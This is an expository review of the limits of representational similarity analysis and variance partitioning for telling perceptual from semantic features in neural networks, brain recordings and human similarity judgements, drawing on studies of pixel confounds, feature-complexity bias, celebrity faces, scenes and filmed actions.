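Researchers can test an analysis by training a network to use certain features, or writing its activations by hand, and then checking whether the analysis recovers what they put in. They cannot check a partition of a brain region's dissimilarity matrix this way, because nobody knows independently which features the region uses. Tests on built systems have shown that RSA scores can be high for systems that use different features and low for networks that compute the same ones.

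### Different features, similar matrices

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, first compared two systems with known formulas, using points in a plane as inputs. One system computes the similarity of two points only from the distance between them, and the other only from the angle between them, seen from the origin. The first set of 100 points formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 units and 76° apart. Both distance and angle separate these clusters, and the two systems' similarity matrices correlated strongly. The second set formed clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. Only distance separates these clusters, and the correlation was low. The researchers call the agreement between unlike systems a mimic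 effect, and its dependence on the choice of inputs a modulation effect.

They found both effects in trained networks too. They trained one copy of VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. They trained other copies on photographs with a single added pixel whose position revealed the category, so that every ship had it in one place and every dog in another. In one condition, the distances between the ten pixel positions correlated with the first copy's distances between the ten categories (Spearman correlation above 0.90). In two other conditions, the distances between positions were either unrelated to the first copy's distances or roughly the reverse of them.

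The pixel networks classified photographs perfectly with the pixel and close to chance without it, while the ordinary network did equally well either way. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the matrix of the network with matching positions agreed with the ordinary network's matrix about as well as the matrices of two ordinary networks agree with each other. Networks with unrelated or reversed positions scored much lower, and all three scored low without the pixel. Moving the pixels should not have lowered the score if the matching network had learnt ordinary visual features and used the pixel only in its final classification step. The comparison used the five images per category closest to the category's average pattern, which favoured differences between categories over differences within them.

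The researchers then replaced the ordinary network with recordings from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. The macaques had seen 3,200 images in eight categories, and the networks learnt from copies of those images with a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels. When the patch positions matched, a network that relied entirely on the patch scored as high as one trained on natural images.

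In both experiments, the researchers had fitted the pixel positions to the matrix they wanted to match, and such a fit is unlikely to arise by accident. Their last experiment therefore placed the pixels without using brain data. It had 910 images of human and animal faces and bodies and of natural and artificial objects. The pixels for living things lay closer to one another than to those for objects, and among living things, the pixels for faces lay close together. Networks trained on five such arrangements matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did, and random positions gave significantly lower scores. Colour and texture may well follow the same hierarchy in real photographs, since a dog looks more like a cat than like a ship.

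The researchers say that wrongly inferring a shared mechanism is "not just possible but also probable", which goes further than their evidence. The recordings came from earlier experiments, so neither the monkeys nor the people saw the added pixels. The researchers' own experiments show that an irrelevant feature can reproduce the geometry of a brain region, but they concede that they cannot tell whether such a feature explains any published result.

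### Whether the geometry is the representation

RSA could be defended by arguing that the geometry is the representation. Philosophers call this view holism: an inner state gets its content from its relations to other inner states, so two systems with the same distances represent the inputs in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the agreement can still disappear when the images change. They add that holism leaves out what many psychologists want to know, such as whether vision identifies an object by its shape or by how its surface reflects light. Whether a representation tracks perceptual or semantic features is a similar question, so holism cannot settle it.

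RSA's developers come closest to an answer in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, where Schütt and colleagues explain that the distance matrix captures what any weighted sum of the activity could extract, if the data are first transformed so that noise is equal in all directions. The pixel network is consistent with this claim, because the category is available in its activations as well. The claim concerns what a later process could read out for a given set of inputs, and does not establish which property of the inputs put the information there.

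Schütt and colleagues also used deep networks and resampled brain recordings to validate tests whose conclusions generalise to new participants and new inputs. These tests do not protect against a confound shared by every input in a category. If every photograph of a ship contains the same telltale pixel, new photographs of ships will contain it too.

Dujmović and colleagues do not object to comparing a system with a table that represents a definite hypothesis, such as a table of differences in brightness. Perceptual and language-derived tables both do this, but the system may still use a feature that is in neither. The researchers mention commonality analysis among the existing remedies for confounds, but know of no statistical method that completely eliminates confounds the experimenter has not identified.

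Similarity among the inputs can make even untrained networks look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared networks by centred kernel alignment, a relative of RSA that uses similarities instead of distances. Two image networks with random weights scored 0.99, higher than a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. This happened because similar images produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. With an adjustment for input similarity, the random pair scored 0.43, well below the trained pair.

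### Simple features dominate the matrix

The opposite error arises when a network computes two features equally well but its activations vary much more with one of them. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave small networks 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which depends on whether inputs differ and so needs an intermediate step. Networks that had learnt to report both features had matrices very similar to those of networks that had learnt to report only the easy one.

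Task difficulty also affected how consistent the matrices were between networks. Among networks trained on images of coloured, textured shapes, the matrices of two that had learnt to name the shape correlated at 0.62 on average, the same as for two untrained networks. The correlation was 0.41 for two that had learnt to name the texture, a harder task. When shape and colour predicted the correct answer equally well, the networks favoured colour, and shape was harder to read from some layers than it had been before training.

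*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) compares an easy and a hard feature that had equal roles in the task. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The two were statistically independent, each had its own output, and the networks learnt to compute both without error on new inputs. The researchers then used each feature's value to predict the activations in the layer before the output, and calculated the share of variance it explained. The easy feature explained far more. Its share kept growing while the networks learnt the hard feature, even though they had mastered the easy one almost at once.

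Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute the hard feature in many ways, and the feature's final value does not capture the intermediate steps. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a separate label for every combination of the relevant inputs. With these labels, the gap vanished when the network had learnt the hard feature first, but persisted when it had learnt both together. Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

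The network still used a feature when its share was small. The researchers added or subtracted the difference between the network's activation patterns for "present" and "absent". This reversed the network's answer about that feature on every input without changing its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change.

RSA magnifies such an imbalance. Suppose the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance in a layer's activations and an unrelated hard feature for 10%, and each has two equally common values. In squared Euclidean distance, two inputs that differ only in the easy feature are then nine times as far apart as two that differ only in the hard one. The two features therefore contribute to the variance in the dissimilarity matrix in a ratio of 81 to 1, and the hard feature explains about 1% of it. With ordinary Euclidean distances, it explains 5%. This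 fits what Lampinen and colleagues found when they compared networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

The bias varies too much to correct for in advance. Convolutional networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object were biased towards colour, the easiest of the three to learn. Networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, were biased towards shape, the slowest to learn. With three objects in the image, both types were biased towards colour and texture. Some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, were slightly biased towards the hard feature. In language models trained on artificial sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance just before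 the output than its number (singular or plural) did, probably because identity had more possible values. A semantic feature with many values could therefore dominate a late layer, just as colour can dominate an earlier one.

*Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, qualifies this finding by pointing out that the easy features play a causal role in the networks' computation. Networks trained on both features resemble those trained on the easy one because they share part of their computation, so an analysis of representations can give a true but incomplete account. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, extend the finding by showing that the problem can arise even when no feature is harder than another. If the inputs have symmetries, many different codes work equally well but produce different matrices. Training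 can even make the code drift, which changes the matrix. They also found this in networks trained on images, where the symmetry is not obvious.

### What a match with a semantic table can establish

A single distinction can dominate a semantic table. Cox, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space*, examined conflicting evidence about the anterior temporal lobes. Damage there impairs people's knowledge of concepts, but 18 of 24 RSA studies had found no semantic structure in the region. One study that did find such structure recorded directly from the surface of the brain. Its data correlated equally well with a full semantic table and with a table that marked only whether things were animate, so the region might have distinguished only animals from objects.

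For their simulation, Cox and colleagues built a semantic table for 100 items from lists of each item's features. Three components accounted for 90% of its variance. The first (81.1%) mainly separated animate from inanimate items, the second (4.4%) separated kinds of animals, and the third (4.0%) separated inanimate things. The researchers simulated 24 measurements of brain activity. Twelve were random, and the other twelve carried one of five codes: only whether an item was animate, any one of the three components, or all three, with four measurements for each component. They added noise at 11 levels and ran 20 simulations at each level.

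The bare signal correlated robustly with the full table at every noise level. The second and third components correlated only weakly with it, and their correlations fell to zero as noise increased. Even without noise, a component that holds 4.4% of a table's variance can correlate with the whole table at only about 0.21, the square root of its share. The code with all three components was the most faithful to the table, but its results were less reliable than the bare signal's because noise averages out less over four measurements than over twelve.

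A positive result therefore shows that the activity carries some part of the semantic table, possibly only its coarsest division. It does not show that the activity reflects degrees of similarity or distinguishes one animal from another. A null result does not rule out semantic content, because the activity may still carry the table's weaker components. Comparing the full table with the animacy table did not separate the bare signal from the complete code, because the bare signal fitted the full table at least as well.

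The researchers' alternative, representational similarity learning, predicts each item's position on each component from the measurements and tests the predictions on items left out of the fitting. They repeat the test among animate items alone and among inanimate items alone, where a signal that carries only animacy cannot predict position. In the simulation, each of the five codes produced a different pattern of successes and failures. When they applied the method to the recordings that had seemed to show only animacy, they found graded semantic structure on several dimensions. This result does not separate meaning from appearance, because feature lists usually include visible features such as fur or wings.

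### How accurately the two methods separate features

In *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*, Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025) simulated brain responses for which they had chosen the unique and shared variance of two feature sets. Variance partitioning slightly overestimated the unique variance. The residual method, applied to the features rather than the responses, tended to underestimate it, and its error was larger with ridge regression than with ordinary regression.

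They then used fMRI recordings of people reading stories, in which 985 semantic features predicted activity in visual cortex. They regarded this effect as spurious because words with different meanings also look different on the screen. When they controlled for the letters in view, with 26 features, both methods removed most of the effect. When they controlled for visual motion, with 4,028 features, variance partitioning left the smallest semantic effect and the ridge version of the residual method left the largest. Taken at face value, the ridge result would mean that visual cortex responds to the meaning of words as well as their appearance. The right answer is known only for the simulation, so comparing the methods on the recordings requires assuming that visual cortex does not track word meaning.

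Ridge regression can leave such an effect because its penalty shrinks the weights. Suppose that a semantic feature correlates at 0.80 with a visual one and that the response depends only on the visual feature. Ordinary regression subtracts 0.80 times the visual feature from the semantic one, and the remainder explains none of the response. A penalty that halves the weight subtracts only 0.40 times the visual feature. The remainder still correlates with the visual feature at 0.55 and explains 31% of the response, when it should explain none. Incomplete removal raises the estimate, so it cannot explain why the method's estimate was too low in the simulation. Schultheiß and colleagues do not explain the low estimate.

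### Errors to expect in a perceptual-or-semantic test

The pixel experiments suggest that a test will give false evidence for meaning whenever the perceptual table omits the visual feature that a network uses. Suppose that a network tracks only texture, and that its table correlates at 0.50 with caption embeddings and at 0.30 with a table of colour and shape. If the captions and the colour-and-shape table correlate with each other at 0.30, the captions uniquely explain 0.18 of the variance and the colour-and-shape table only 0.02, so a purely perceptual network looks semantic. The remedy is to change the suspected feature in the images and repeat the test, as in the experiments that removed the pixel. In a workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović's group likewise calls for RSA studies that manipulate images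 on theoretical grounds.

Comparing two systems within categories rules out some spurious agreement between them. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, find the direction in each system's activations that best separates two categories, such as cats and dogs. They then check whether both systems place the same individual cats closest to the dogs. A pixel in the same place in every cat picture could not produce such agreement. The correlation was 0.57 between two macaques and averaged 0.29 between 43 image networks and the macaques. The measure does not identify the features behind the agreement, so a visual property that varies from cat to cat could still produce spurious agreement.

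An early layer of a random network may match the perceptual table without having learnt anything, which can produce a false perceptual result. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the match comes from training. Adjusting for input similarity is a poor remedy because that similarity is itself perceptual, so the adjustment would remove part of what the test is meant to measure.

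A network that computes both colour and category may seem to track only colour if colour accounts for most of the distance between its activations. Before concluding that category is absent, a researcher should try to predict each feature from the activations on new inputs, and compare the accuracy with that for an untrained copy. The researcher can then change the activations along the direction for one feature, as Lampinen and colleagues did, to test whether the network's output depends on that feature. If two networks differ, the researcher should also check that the difference exceeds the variation among separately trained copies of each.

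The anterior temporal simulations predict that researchers will mistake a coarse category signal for a detailed map of meaning. Adding a table of broad categories as a third candidate helps, but a correlation between whole tables can still miss weak components. Researchers can address both problems by predicting the components of the semantic table one at a time and testing within animals and within objects.

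The residual method can leave perceptual information in the language-derived features, and this information can be mistaken for meaning in an early layer. One can check for this by trying to predict the residuals from the perceptual features on new inputs. If the prediction succeeds, the removal was incomplete, and variance partitioning with a separate penalty for each feature set is the better choice.

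## Human similarity judgements

Researchers can tell people which features to compare, so similarity judgements allow a check that most brain recordings do not. If people rate how alike two faces look, their ratings should depend on visual differences rather than biographical ones. Shoham, Grosbard and colleagues (2024) tested this with celebrities in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Visual and Semantic Information*. Biography explained little of the ratings when people looked at the faces, but a great deal when they recalled them.

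### Famous faces, seen and recalled

The researchers chose 20 celebrities (nine politicians and eleven entertainers), which gives 190 pairs. Twenty people saw the photographs two at a time and rated the visual similarity of the faces from 1 (very similar) to 6 (very dissimilar). Another 19 saw only the names and rated from memory how alike the faces looked. Their instructions emphasised that the ratings should depend on appearance.

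Three networks supplied the candidate tables, which contain the cosine distances between embeddings:

- VGG-16 was the visual candidate. The researchers trained this image classifier to recognise 8,749 people and then tuned it on 15 photographs of each celebrity.
- SGPT was the semantic candidate. This language model gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar content. Its input was the first paragraph of each celebrity's Wikipedia article, which lists offices or awards and does not describe the face.
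- CLIP was the mixed candidate. It learnt from 400 million images to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Its input here was the photographs.

The VGG-16 and SGPT tables correlated at 0.09, far lower than one would expect for ordinary photographs of objects or scenes. CLIP's table correlated at 0.49 with VGG-16's and 0.52 with SGPT's.

The SGPT table mostly reflects occupation. It correlated at 0.76 with a table that records only whether two people have the same occupation, and its contribution to the ratings shrank when the researchers controlled for occupation. A match with this table may therefore reflect one coarse division, as with the animate–inanimate signal in the anterior temporal lobes. The table also correlated at 0.27 with gender, probably because the articles use words such as "actress". Gender is visible in most faces, so the text carries some perceptual information.

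Two more groups rated the same celebrities by biography, ignoring appearance. The table below shows each network's partial correlation with the ratings, controlling for the other two networks and averaged over participants.

| People compared | They saw | VGG-16 | CLIP | SGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | photographs | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Appearance | names | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Biography | photographs | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
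| Biography | names | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The values of 0.07, 0.08 and 0.04 do not differ reliably from zero. The text therefore added nothing detectable across participants when people compared the appearance of faces they could see. When people compared appearance from memory, the text added more than either of the other networks. They still remembered something of the faces, since VGG-16 also contributed and the average ratings in the two appearance tasks correlated at 0.77. But only the recalled faces clustered into politicians and entertainers.

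### The face ratings as a partition

The researchers also fitted regressions to the average appearance ratings, adding VGG-16 first, then CLIP, then SGPT. For viewed faces, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.51 and then 0.52. For recalled faces, it rose from 0.17 to 0.52 and then 0.66. Because CLIP was added before SGPT, any remaining variance that both could explain counts toward CLIP, which matters most for recall.

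A partition between VGG-16 and SGPT needs two scores that the published tables lack, one for SGPT alone and one for the pair. Both can be worked out from the published figures. The t-value of CLIP in the full regression gives the amount by which R² would fall without it:

fall in R² = t² × (1 − R²) / 186

For recall, R² falls by 6.73² × (1 − 0.664) / 186 = 0.082, where 186 is the number of pairs minus the four regression coefficients. VGG-16 and SGPT together therefore explain 0.582 of the variance in the recall ratings. The same calculation gives 0.447 for viewing. These scores, together with the R² of VGG-16 alone and the correlation of 0.09 between the VGG-16 and SGPT tables, imply that the ratings correlate with the SGPT table at 0.36 for viewing and 0.68 for recall.

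Shoham and colleagues did not report this partition, which is calculated from rounded published figures. All values are percentages of the variance in the average ratings. The rows for objects come from a second experiment, described below.

| Ratings of appearance | VGG-16 alone | SGPT alone | Both | Unique VGG-16 | Unique SGPT | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, viewed | 35 | 13 | 45 | 32 | 9 | 3 |
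| Faces, recalled | 17 | 46 | 58 | 12 | 41 | 5 |
| Objects, viewed | 38 | 21 | 51 | 30 | 13 | 8 |
| Objects, recalled | 22 | 51 | 63 | 12 | 41 | 10 |

For recalled faces, the text's unique part is 43% when calculated from the rounded regression coefficients and 41% when calculated from the t-values, so the figures are accurate to within a percentage point or two. The reversal between viewing and recall is far larger than that. The shared part is small because the two tables hardly correlate, so almost all of the explained variance can be assigned to one candidate or the other.

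The text's unique 9% for viewed faces is less secure, because it falls to about 1% once CLIP is in the regression, even though CLIP received only the photographs. Politicians and entertainers may differ in visible ways that VGG-16 does not capture, such as hairstyle or expression. CLIP may also have recognised the celebrities, since the researchers had selected people whose photographs it could match to their names, and its embedding of a familiar face may reflect information from captions about that person. For recalled faces, SGPT still adds 15% with both other networks in the regression.

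The three networks leave 48% of the variance unexplained for viewing and 34% for recall, and noise accounts for only part of this. In both tasks, one person's ratings correlated at 0.51 with the average of the others'. With about 20 raters, that level of agreement implies that nearly 90% of the variance in the average ratings is predictable in principle. The three tables therefore don't capture some of what people see in faces.

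The significance tests in these regressions treat the 190 pairs as independent, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. SGPT's contribution to viewing has p = 0.036 in the regression but p = 0.061 in the test across participants. Its contribution to recall is strong in both. With only 20 faces, a real limitation is that neither test shows whether the result would hold for other celebrities.

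### Objects, whose definitions describe how they look

Shoham and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 everyday objects, giving SGPT a definition of each. Appearance and meaning are harder to separate for objects, so they chose the 20 from a pool of 80 to make the VGG-16 and SGPT tables as different as possible. The correlation between the tables was still 0.17.

The partition for recalled objects resembles the one for recalled faces, with 12% unique to VGG-16 and 41% unique to the text. For viewed objects, however, the text and VGG-16 each had a partial correlation of 0.24 in the test across participants. The overall change between viewing and recall fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

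The definitions may explain some of this. One defines an apple as "a round fruit with shiny red or green skin", and another describes a banana as long, curved and yellow. A language model's embedding of such a definition encodes the object's shape and colour, so the model's unique contribution may be perceptual. The results for faces are better evidence that meaning affects judgements of appearance, because a list of offices and awards contains very little about how a person looks.

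### Two readings of CLIP's contribution

Beyond what VGG-16 and SGPT explain, CLIP explains about another 8% of the variance in similarity judgements for both viewed and recalled faces, 2% for viewed objects and 5% for recalled objects. Shoham and colleagues interpret this as evidence for an integrated visual-semantic representation, in which learning facts about people and things shapes the visual features that the mind uses. But CLIP also has a different architecture from VGG-16 and learnt from far more images, so its advantage may come from being a better vision model rather than from the captions.

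For one experiment, researchers photographed 20 students and their friends, whom neither the raters nor the networks were likely to know. CLIP's partial correlation with the similarity ratings was 0.21, and VGG-16's was 0.09. CLIP was unlikely to have biographical knowledge of these people, so its advantage probably came from something visible in the photographs. The experiment does not show whether CLIP learned to use those visible features because it was trained with captions.

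VGG-16 did better than CLIP at telling whether two photographs showed the same person when tested on faces that neither network had learnt. This may explain why VGG-16 predicts the similarity ratings less well. A network trained to identify people has to ignore expression and hairstyle, which change from one photograph to the next, but a person rating visual similarity may well take them into account.

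A vision model can match human similarity judgements better than VGG-16 does without learning from language. In *Predicting human perceptual similarity and memory false alarms*, Kurilenko, Le and colleagues (2024) asked people to arrange pictures by visual similarity. One group arranged 25 pictures from five categories, and another arranged 30 pictures from the single category "space". In both sets, DINOv2, which learnt from images without labels or captions, matched the arrangements better than CLIP, VGG-16 or SGPT. These comparisons did not cover familiar faces, where language could matter more.

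*Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* reports the opposite order for pictures of materials. OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, correlated at 0.35 with people's visual judgements, and DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, correlated at 0.29. But OpenCLIP was trained on over two billion image-text pairs, a larger dataset than DINO's, so this comparison can't separate the effect of captions from that of data either. Separating them would require two networks with the same design and the same training images, only one of which also learns from text.

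### Scenes and their captions

Unlike the text used in the face experiments, which says little about appearance, captions describe what is visible. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, had 63 people arrange 100 photographs of natural scenes on a screen, placing similar scenes close together. In another session, at least a week apart, the same people arranged 100 sentences that described the scenes. An asterisk hid each sentence until the participant pointed at it. A third session used photographs hidden in the same way, to check whether the extra load on memory mattered.

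The average table for the photographs and the average table for the captions had a Spearman correlation of 0.78, but between individuals the correlation was only 0.16. Averaging cancels out individual differences, which can explain the gap. By a rough calculation, if two people who arrange the same kind of material agree at about 0.19, averaging over 63 people raises a correlation of 0.16 between photographs and captions to 0.78. On that assumption, a person's arrangement of photographs resembles a stranger's arrangement of captions almost as much as a stranger's arrangement of photographs. The photograph and caption arrangements also agreed in the first session, before anyone had seen the other material, so people were not just reproducing an earlier arrangement.

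Two features of the design make agreement between the two tasks more likely. An algorithm chose the 100 scenes to spread as widely as possible over the space of caption embeddings, so they differed greatly in meaning, but nothing ensured an equally wide range of colours or layouts. The instructions also asked people to judge similarity without mentioning appearance. People who put two beaches together in both tasks may have done so each time because both scenes show a beach.

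The researchers then used the arrangements to predict the brain activity of eight other people who had viewed the same photographs in an fMRI scanner. For each small sphere of brain tissue, they weighted the participants' tables to fit the activity for 70 scenes and tested the prediction on the other 30. The predictions correlated with the measured table at up to 0.363 for the photograph arrangements and 0.353 for the caption arrangements. Both predicted activity in much the same middle and higher visual areas. The caption arrangements still did so when the researchers used only those made by people who had not yet seen the photographs.

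The researchers combined the two kinds of judgement for the first session to find out what each adds. The joint prediction reached 0.34, or about 12% of the variance. The photographs uniquely explained at most 3.7% at any location and the captions at most 2.5%, and neither contribution was significant after correction for the number of locations tested. In the uncorrected maps, the captions' contribution is more widespread, especially in the left hemisphere, and the photographs' contribution is mainly in the right. With thousands of locations and a threshold of p < 0.05, chance alone would produce scattered areas like these, and the researchers urge caution about the difference between hemispheres. But with only eight brains, the study could also have missed a small real contribution.

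These results count against a sharp division between perceptual and semantic representations, at least for natural scenes that people compare freely. If a researcher used the photograph arrangements as the perceptual table and the caption arrangements as the semantic one, the two would share most of the variance they explained, so the partition could not show whether the visual areas were perceptual or semantic. The tables differ much more in whether people saw a picture or read a sentence than in which features they compared. A beach or a train is easy to see in a scene and easy to put into words. The office a politician holds is easy to put into words but hard to see in a face, which is why the partition for faces had so little shared variance.

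Simkova and colleagues consider whether people pictured the scenes while reading, which would make the caption arrangements partly visual. They reply that the embeddings of MPNet, a language model with no access to images, fitted the judgements in a similar way. This shows that text can supply much of the structure, but the structure may still include visual content, because text also describes how things look.

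The researchers found some differences between the two tasks when they compared the judgements with networks. They used two image networks with the same design and training images. One was trained to name the categories in a picture, and the other to predict the MPNet embedding of its caption. The network trained on embeddings fitted both kinds of judgement better. It also fitted the photograph arrangements, but not the caption arrangements, better than the MPNet embeddings themselves did. People arranging the photographs probably used visual details that the captions left out.

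Text can nevertheless predict judgements of pictures very well. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) reports that caption embeddings from models trained only on text matched people's judgements of image similarity better than the features of vision-only models did. This conflicts with the advantage that Kurilenko and colleagues found for DINOv2. The conflict could arise partly because Kurilenko's participants had to arrange pictures by visual similarity, and partly because the two studies used different pictures and captions. Most of the captions in the Bavaresco study came from vision-language models, and the longer ones listed details such as the colours of a locomotive and its wagons. A match with such a caption is evidence that it describes what people compared, which may be how the scene looks.

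### Filmed actions and a third kind of feature

Dividing features into perceptual and semantic tables assumes that these are the features people care about. In *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions*, Dima, Tomita and colleagues (2022) tested three groups of features on three-second videos of everyday actions such as eating, driving and gardening. In the first experiment, 300 people each arranged 30 of 152 videos by similarity. In the second, 53 people each arranged all 65 videos in a second set. Participants chose their own criteria.

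The researchers began with 17 features and kept the ten that correlated with the arrangements in at least one experiment:

- Visual features: whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and the last layer of the image classifier AlexNet.
- Action features: the category of the action, the body parts involved, the use of objects and the amount of activity.
- Social-affective features: the number of people, how social the event was, how pleasant it was and how intense it was.

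They had selected the videos to keep the features as independent as possible, and the visual features correlated only weakly with the rest.

For cross-validation, they randomly split the judgements into two halves 100 times. In the second experiment, each half contained different people. They fitted all seven combinations of the three groups to the average table of one half and compared the predictions with the average table of the other, using the square of Kendall's τ_A as the score. They then calculated the unique and shared parts from the seven scores by the usual subtraction.

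Social-affective features made the largest unique contribution to the similarity judgements. In the first experiment, it was more than twice that of either visual or action features. In the second, it was six times as large, and neither of the other groups contributed reliably. Social-affective features also explained more than the other two groups combined. Most of their contribution came from how pleasant and how intense the events were, followed by the number of people. Contributions shared between groups were not significant. The result held when the researchers moved the amount of activity to the visual group, added a more detailed model of motion, or replaced the action categories with finer distances between verbs.

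In the second experiment, all ten features together scored 0.18. Judgements from one half of the participants predicted those from the other half with a score of 0.25, so the features captured over 70% of what was predictable. These scores are squared τ_A values and are not comparable with the percentages for faces. If the distances were normally distributed, a squared τ_A of 0.18 would correspond to a squared Pearson correlation of about 0.38. In the first experiment, the features scored 0.06, while the other half of the data scored only 0.04. The researchers attribute this to the low reliability of those judgements, which makes the second experiment the better guide.

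The split tests whether the result holds for new judgements, but the same videos appear in both halves. The second experiment partly makes up for this because it used different videos. The comparison between the groups is also uneven because people rated how pleasant and intense each video was, and their ratings can reflect any cue in it, including facial expressions that AlexNet was not trained to recognise. Better visual features might explain some of the variance now attributed to social-affective features.

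The pleasantness of an event is partly perceptual and partly semantic, because a viewer can see a smile or a raised fist but also has to understand what is going on. If Dima and colleagues had tested only visual features against action categories, they would have missed the features that mattered most. A text embedding of a description would probably have captured some of them, since words like "fighting" and "cuddling" have strong emotional associations, but their contribution would then have counted as "meaning" in general in the partition.

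The researchers also used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain activity of 15 people while they watched half-second clips from the first set. Visual features explained a unique share of the variation in brain responses from 66 to 138 milliseconds after a clip began, and action features did so from 162 to 598 milliseconds. Social-affective features, which had dominated the similarity judgements, appeared last, from 446 to 782 milliseconds. The brain responses reflected these features even though the viewers were asked only to notice when two clips in a row showed the same action.

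### The question shapes the answer

SGPT's partial correlation with people's similarity judgements was 0.25 when they saw the names of 20 celebrities and compared their appearance, and 0.60 when they saw the same names and compared biographies. *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres* describes a starker change. Participants saw three of 36 pictures and words at a time and picked the odd one out. When they chose by appearance, the resulting similarity table separated pictures from words. When they chose by concept, it grouped pictures and words together by type of object. Each table records similarity only in the respect participants were asked about, not the overall similarity of the stimuli.

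Some instructions name the features to consider. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, people compared 190 kinds of object. The instructions for perceptual similarity suggested thinking about size, colour and shape, while those for conceptual similarity suggested thinking about what the object is for and how one would interact with it. A third version concerned the contexts in which the objects occur. A table of colours and shapes would predict the perceptual judgements well partly because the instructions mentioned those features, and texture would predict them badly partly because the instructions omitted it. The study also separates conceptual from contextual similarity, which other studies combine in a single semantic table.

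Leaving the criteria open, as Simkova and Dima did, avoids this but creates another difficulty. If half of the participants sorted objects by colour and the other half by use, the average table would reflect both criteria even though no participant used both. The size of a unique part would then depend on how many people chose a criterion and how strongly each of them relied on it. Mur and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, suggest that a more specific instruction might make people agree more, but that this could depend on the property, for example, colour or aesthetic appeal.

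A judgement shows that people have some information and can use it to answer a question, but not at what stage the information had its effect. In the recall task, the memory of a politician's face may have drifted towards the faces of other politicians. People may equally have had only a vague image and filled the gap with what they knew when they chose a number. Shoham and colleagues acknowledge that ratings cannot separate a representation from the decision that follows it.

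The recall result also affects studies that use judgements as candidate tables. Martin, Douglas and colleagues (2018, *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features*) built their visual table from the ratings of 1,185 people, who saw pairs of words and judged how alike the named objects look. Shoham and colleagues obtained their recall ratings in the same way, and the text uniquely explained about 41% of the variance in them. A visual table built this way is likely to reflect a good deal of meaning. In a partition, variance that belongs to the semantic table would then be assigned to the visual table or to the shared part, and a brain region that tracks meaning could appear to track appearance.

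## Brain recordings

Instructions affect similarity judgements, so researchers also record brain activity from people who look at pictures without comparing them. Groen and colleagues collected both kinds of data from the same people, using the same photographs. In an fMRI scanner, twenty participants saw each scene for half a second while they reported which arm of a small cross had grown longer. On another day, they arranged the scenes on a screen by similarity, using any criteria they liked. The arrangements reflected both what people do in a scene and its visual features. In two brain areas that respond strongly to scenes, only the visual features made a clear independent contribution to explaining the activity.

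### Scenes chosen to separate function from visual features

Groen and colleagues compared three candidate tables. People labelled the actions possible in each scene for the function table, and the objects in it for the object table. The visual table came from a late layer of a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The researchers selected 30 scene categories to keep the tables as different as possible, which left correlations of only 0.23 to 0.26 between them.

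An earlier study of 311 scene categories, by Greene and colleagues in 2016, shows roughly how much the selection mattered. In that study, 27.4% of the explained variance in people's judgements was common to all three tables, compared with 8.4% in the new arrangements. The unique parts also changed, and are given below as percentages of the variance that the three candidates explain together.

| Target | Function | Vision network | Objects |
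|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgements, 311 categories | 45.2 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Earlier judgements, 30 selected categories | 42.8 | 28.0 | 0.003 |
| New arrangements, 30 selected categories | 37.6 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Parahippocampal place area | 0.3 | 71.1 | 5.3 |
| Occipital place area | 2.6 | 68.9 | 2.3 |
| Medial place area | 41.5 | 38.7 | 3.2 |

Restricting the earlier judgements to the 30 selected categories raised the network's unique part from 7.1% to 28.0%. The size of a unique part therefore depends on which pictures are used, so percentages from studies with different pictures are not comparable.

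The percentages are also shares of the explained variance, not of the total. The three candidates together explained 50.3% of the variance in the new arrangements, so function uniquely explained 19% of the total and the network 15%. The brain data were much noisier. Half of the participants saw one set of photographs from the 30 categories and half saw another. The average tables of the two halves correlated at 0.73 for the arrangements, but only at 0.26 for the parahippocampal place area, 0.23 for the occipital place area and 0.06 for the medial place area. By the standard formula for pooling two halves, about 84% of the variance in the average arrangement table is repeatable, compared with 41% in the parahippocampal table and 11% in the medial one. Function's large share in the medial place area is therefore a share of very little variance, and none of the three candidates correlated reliably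 with that area's table.

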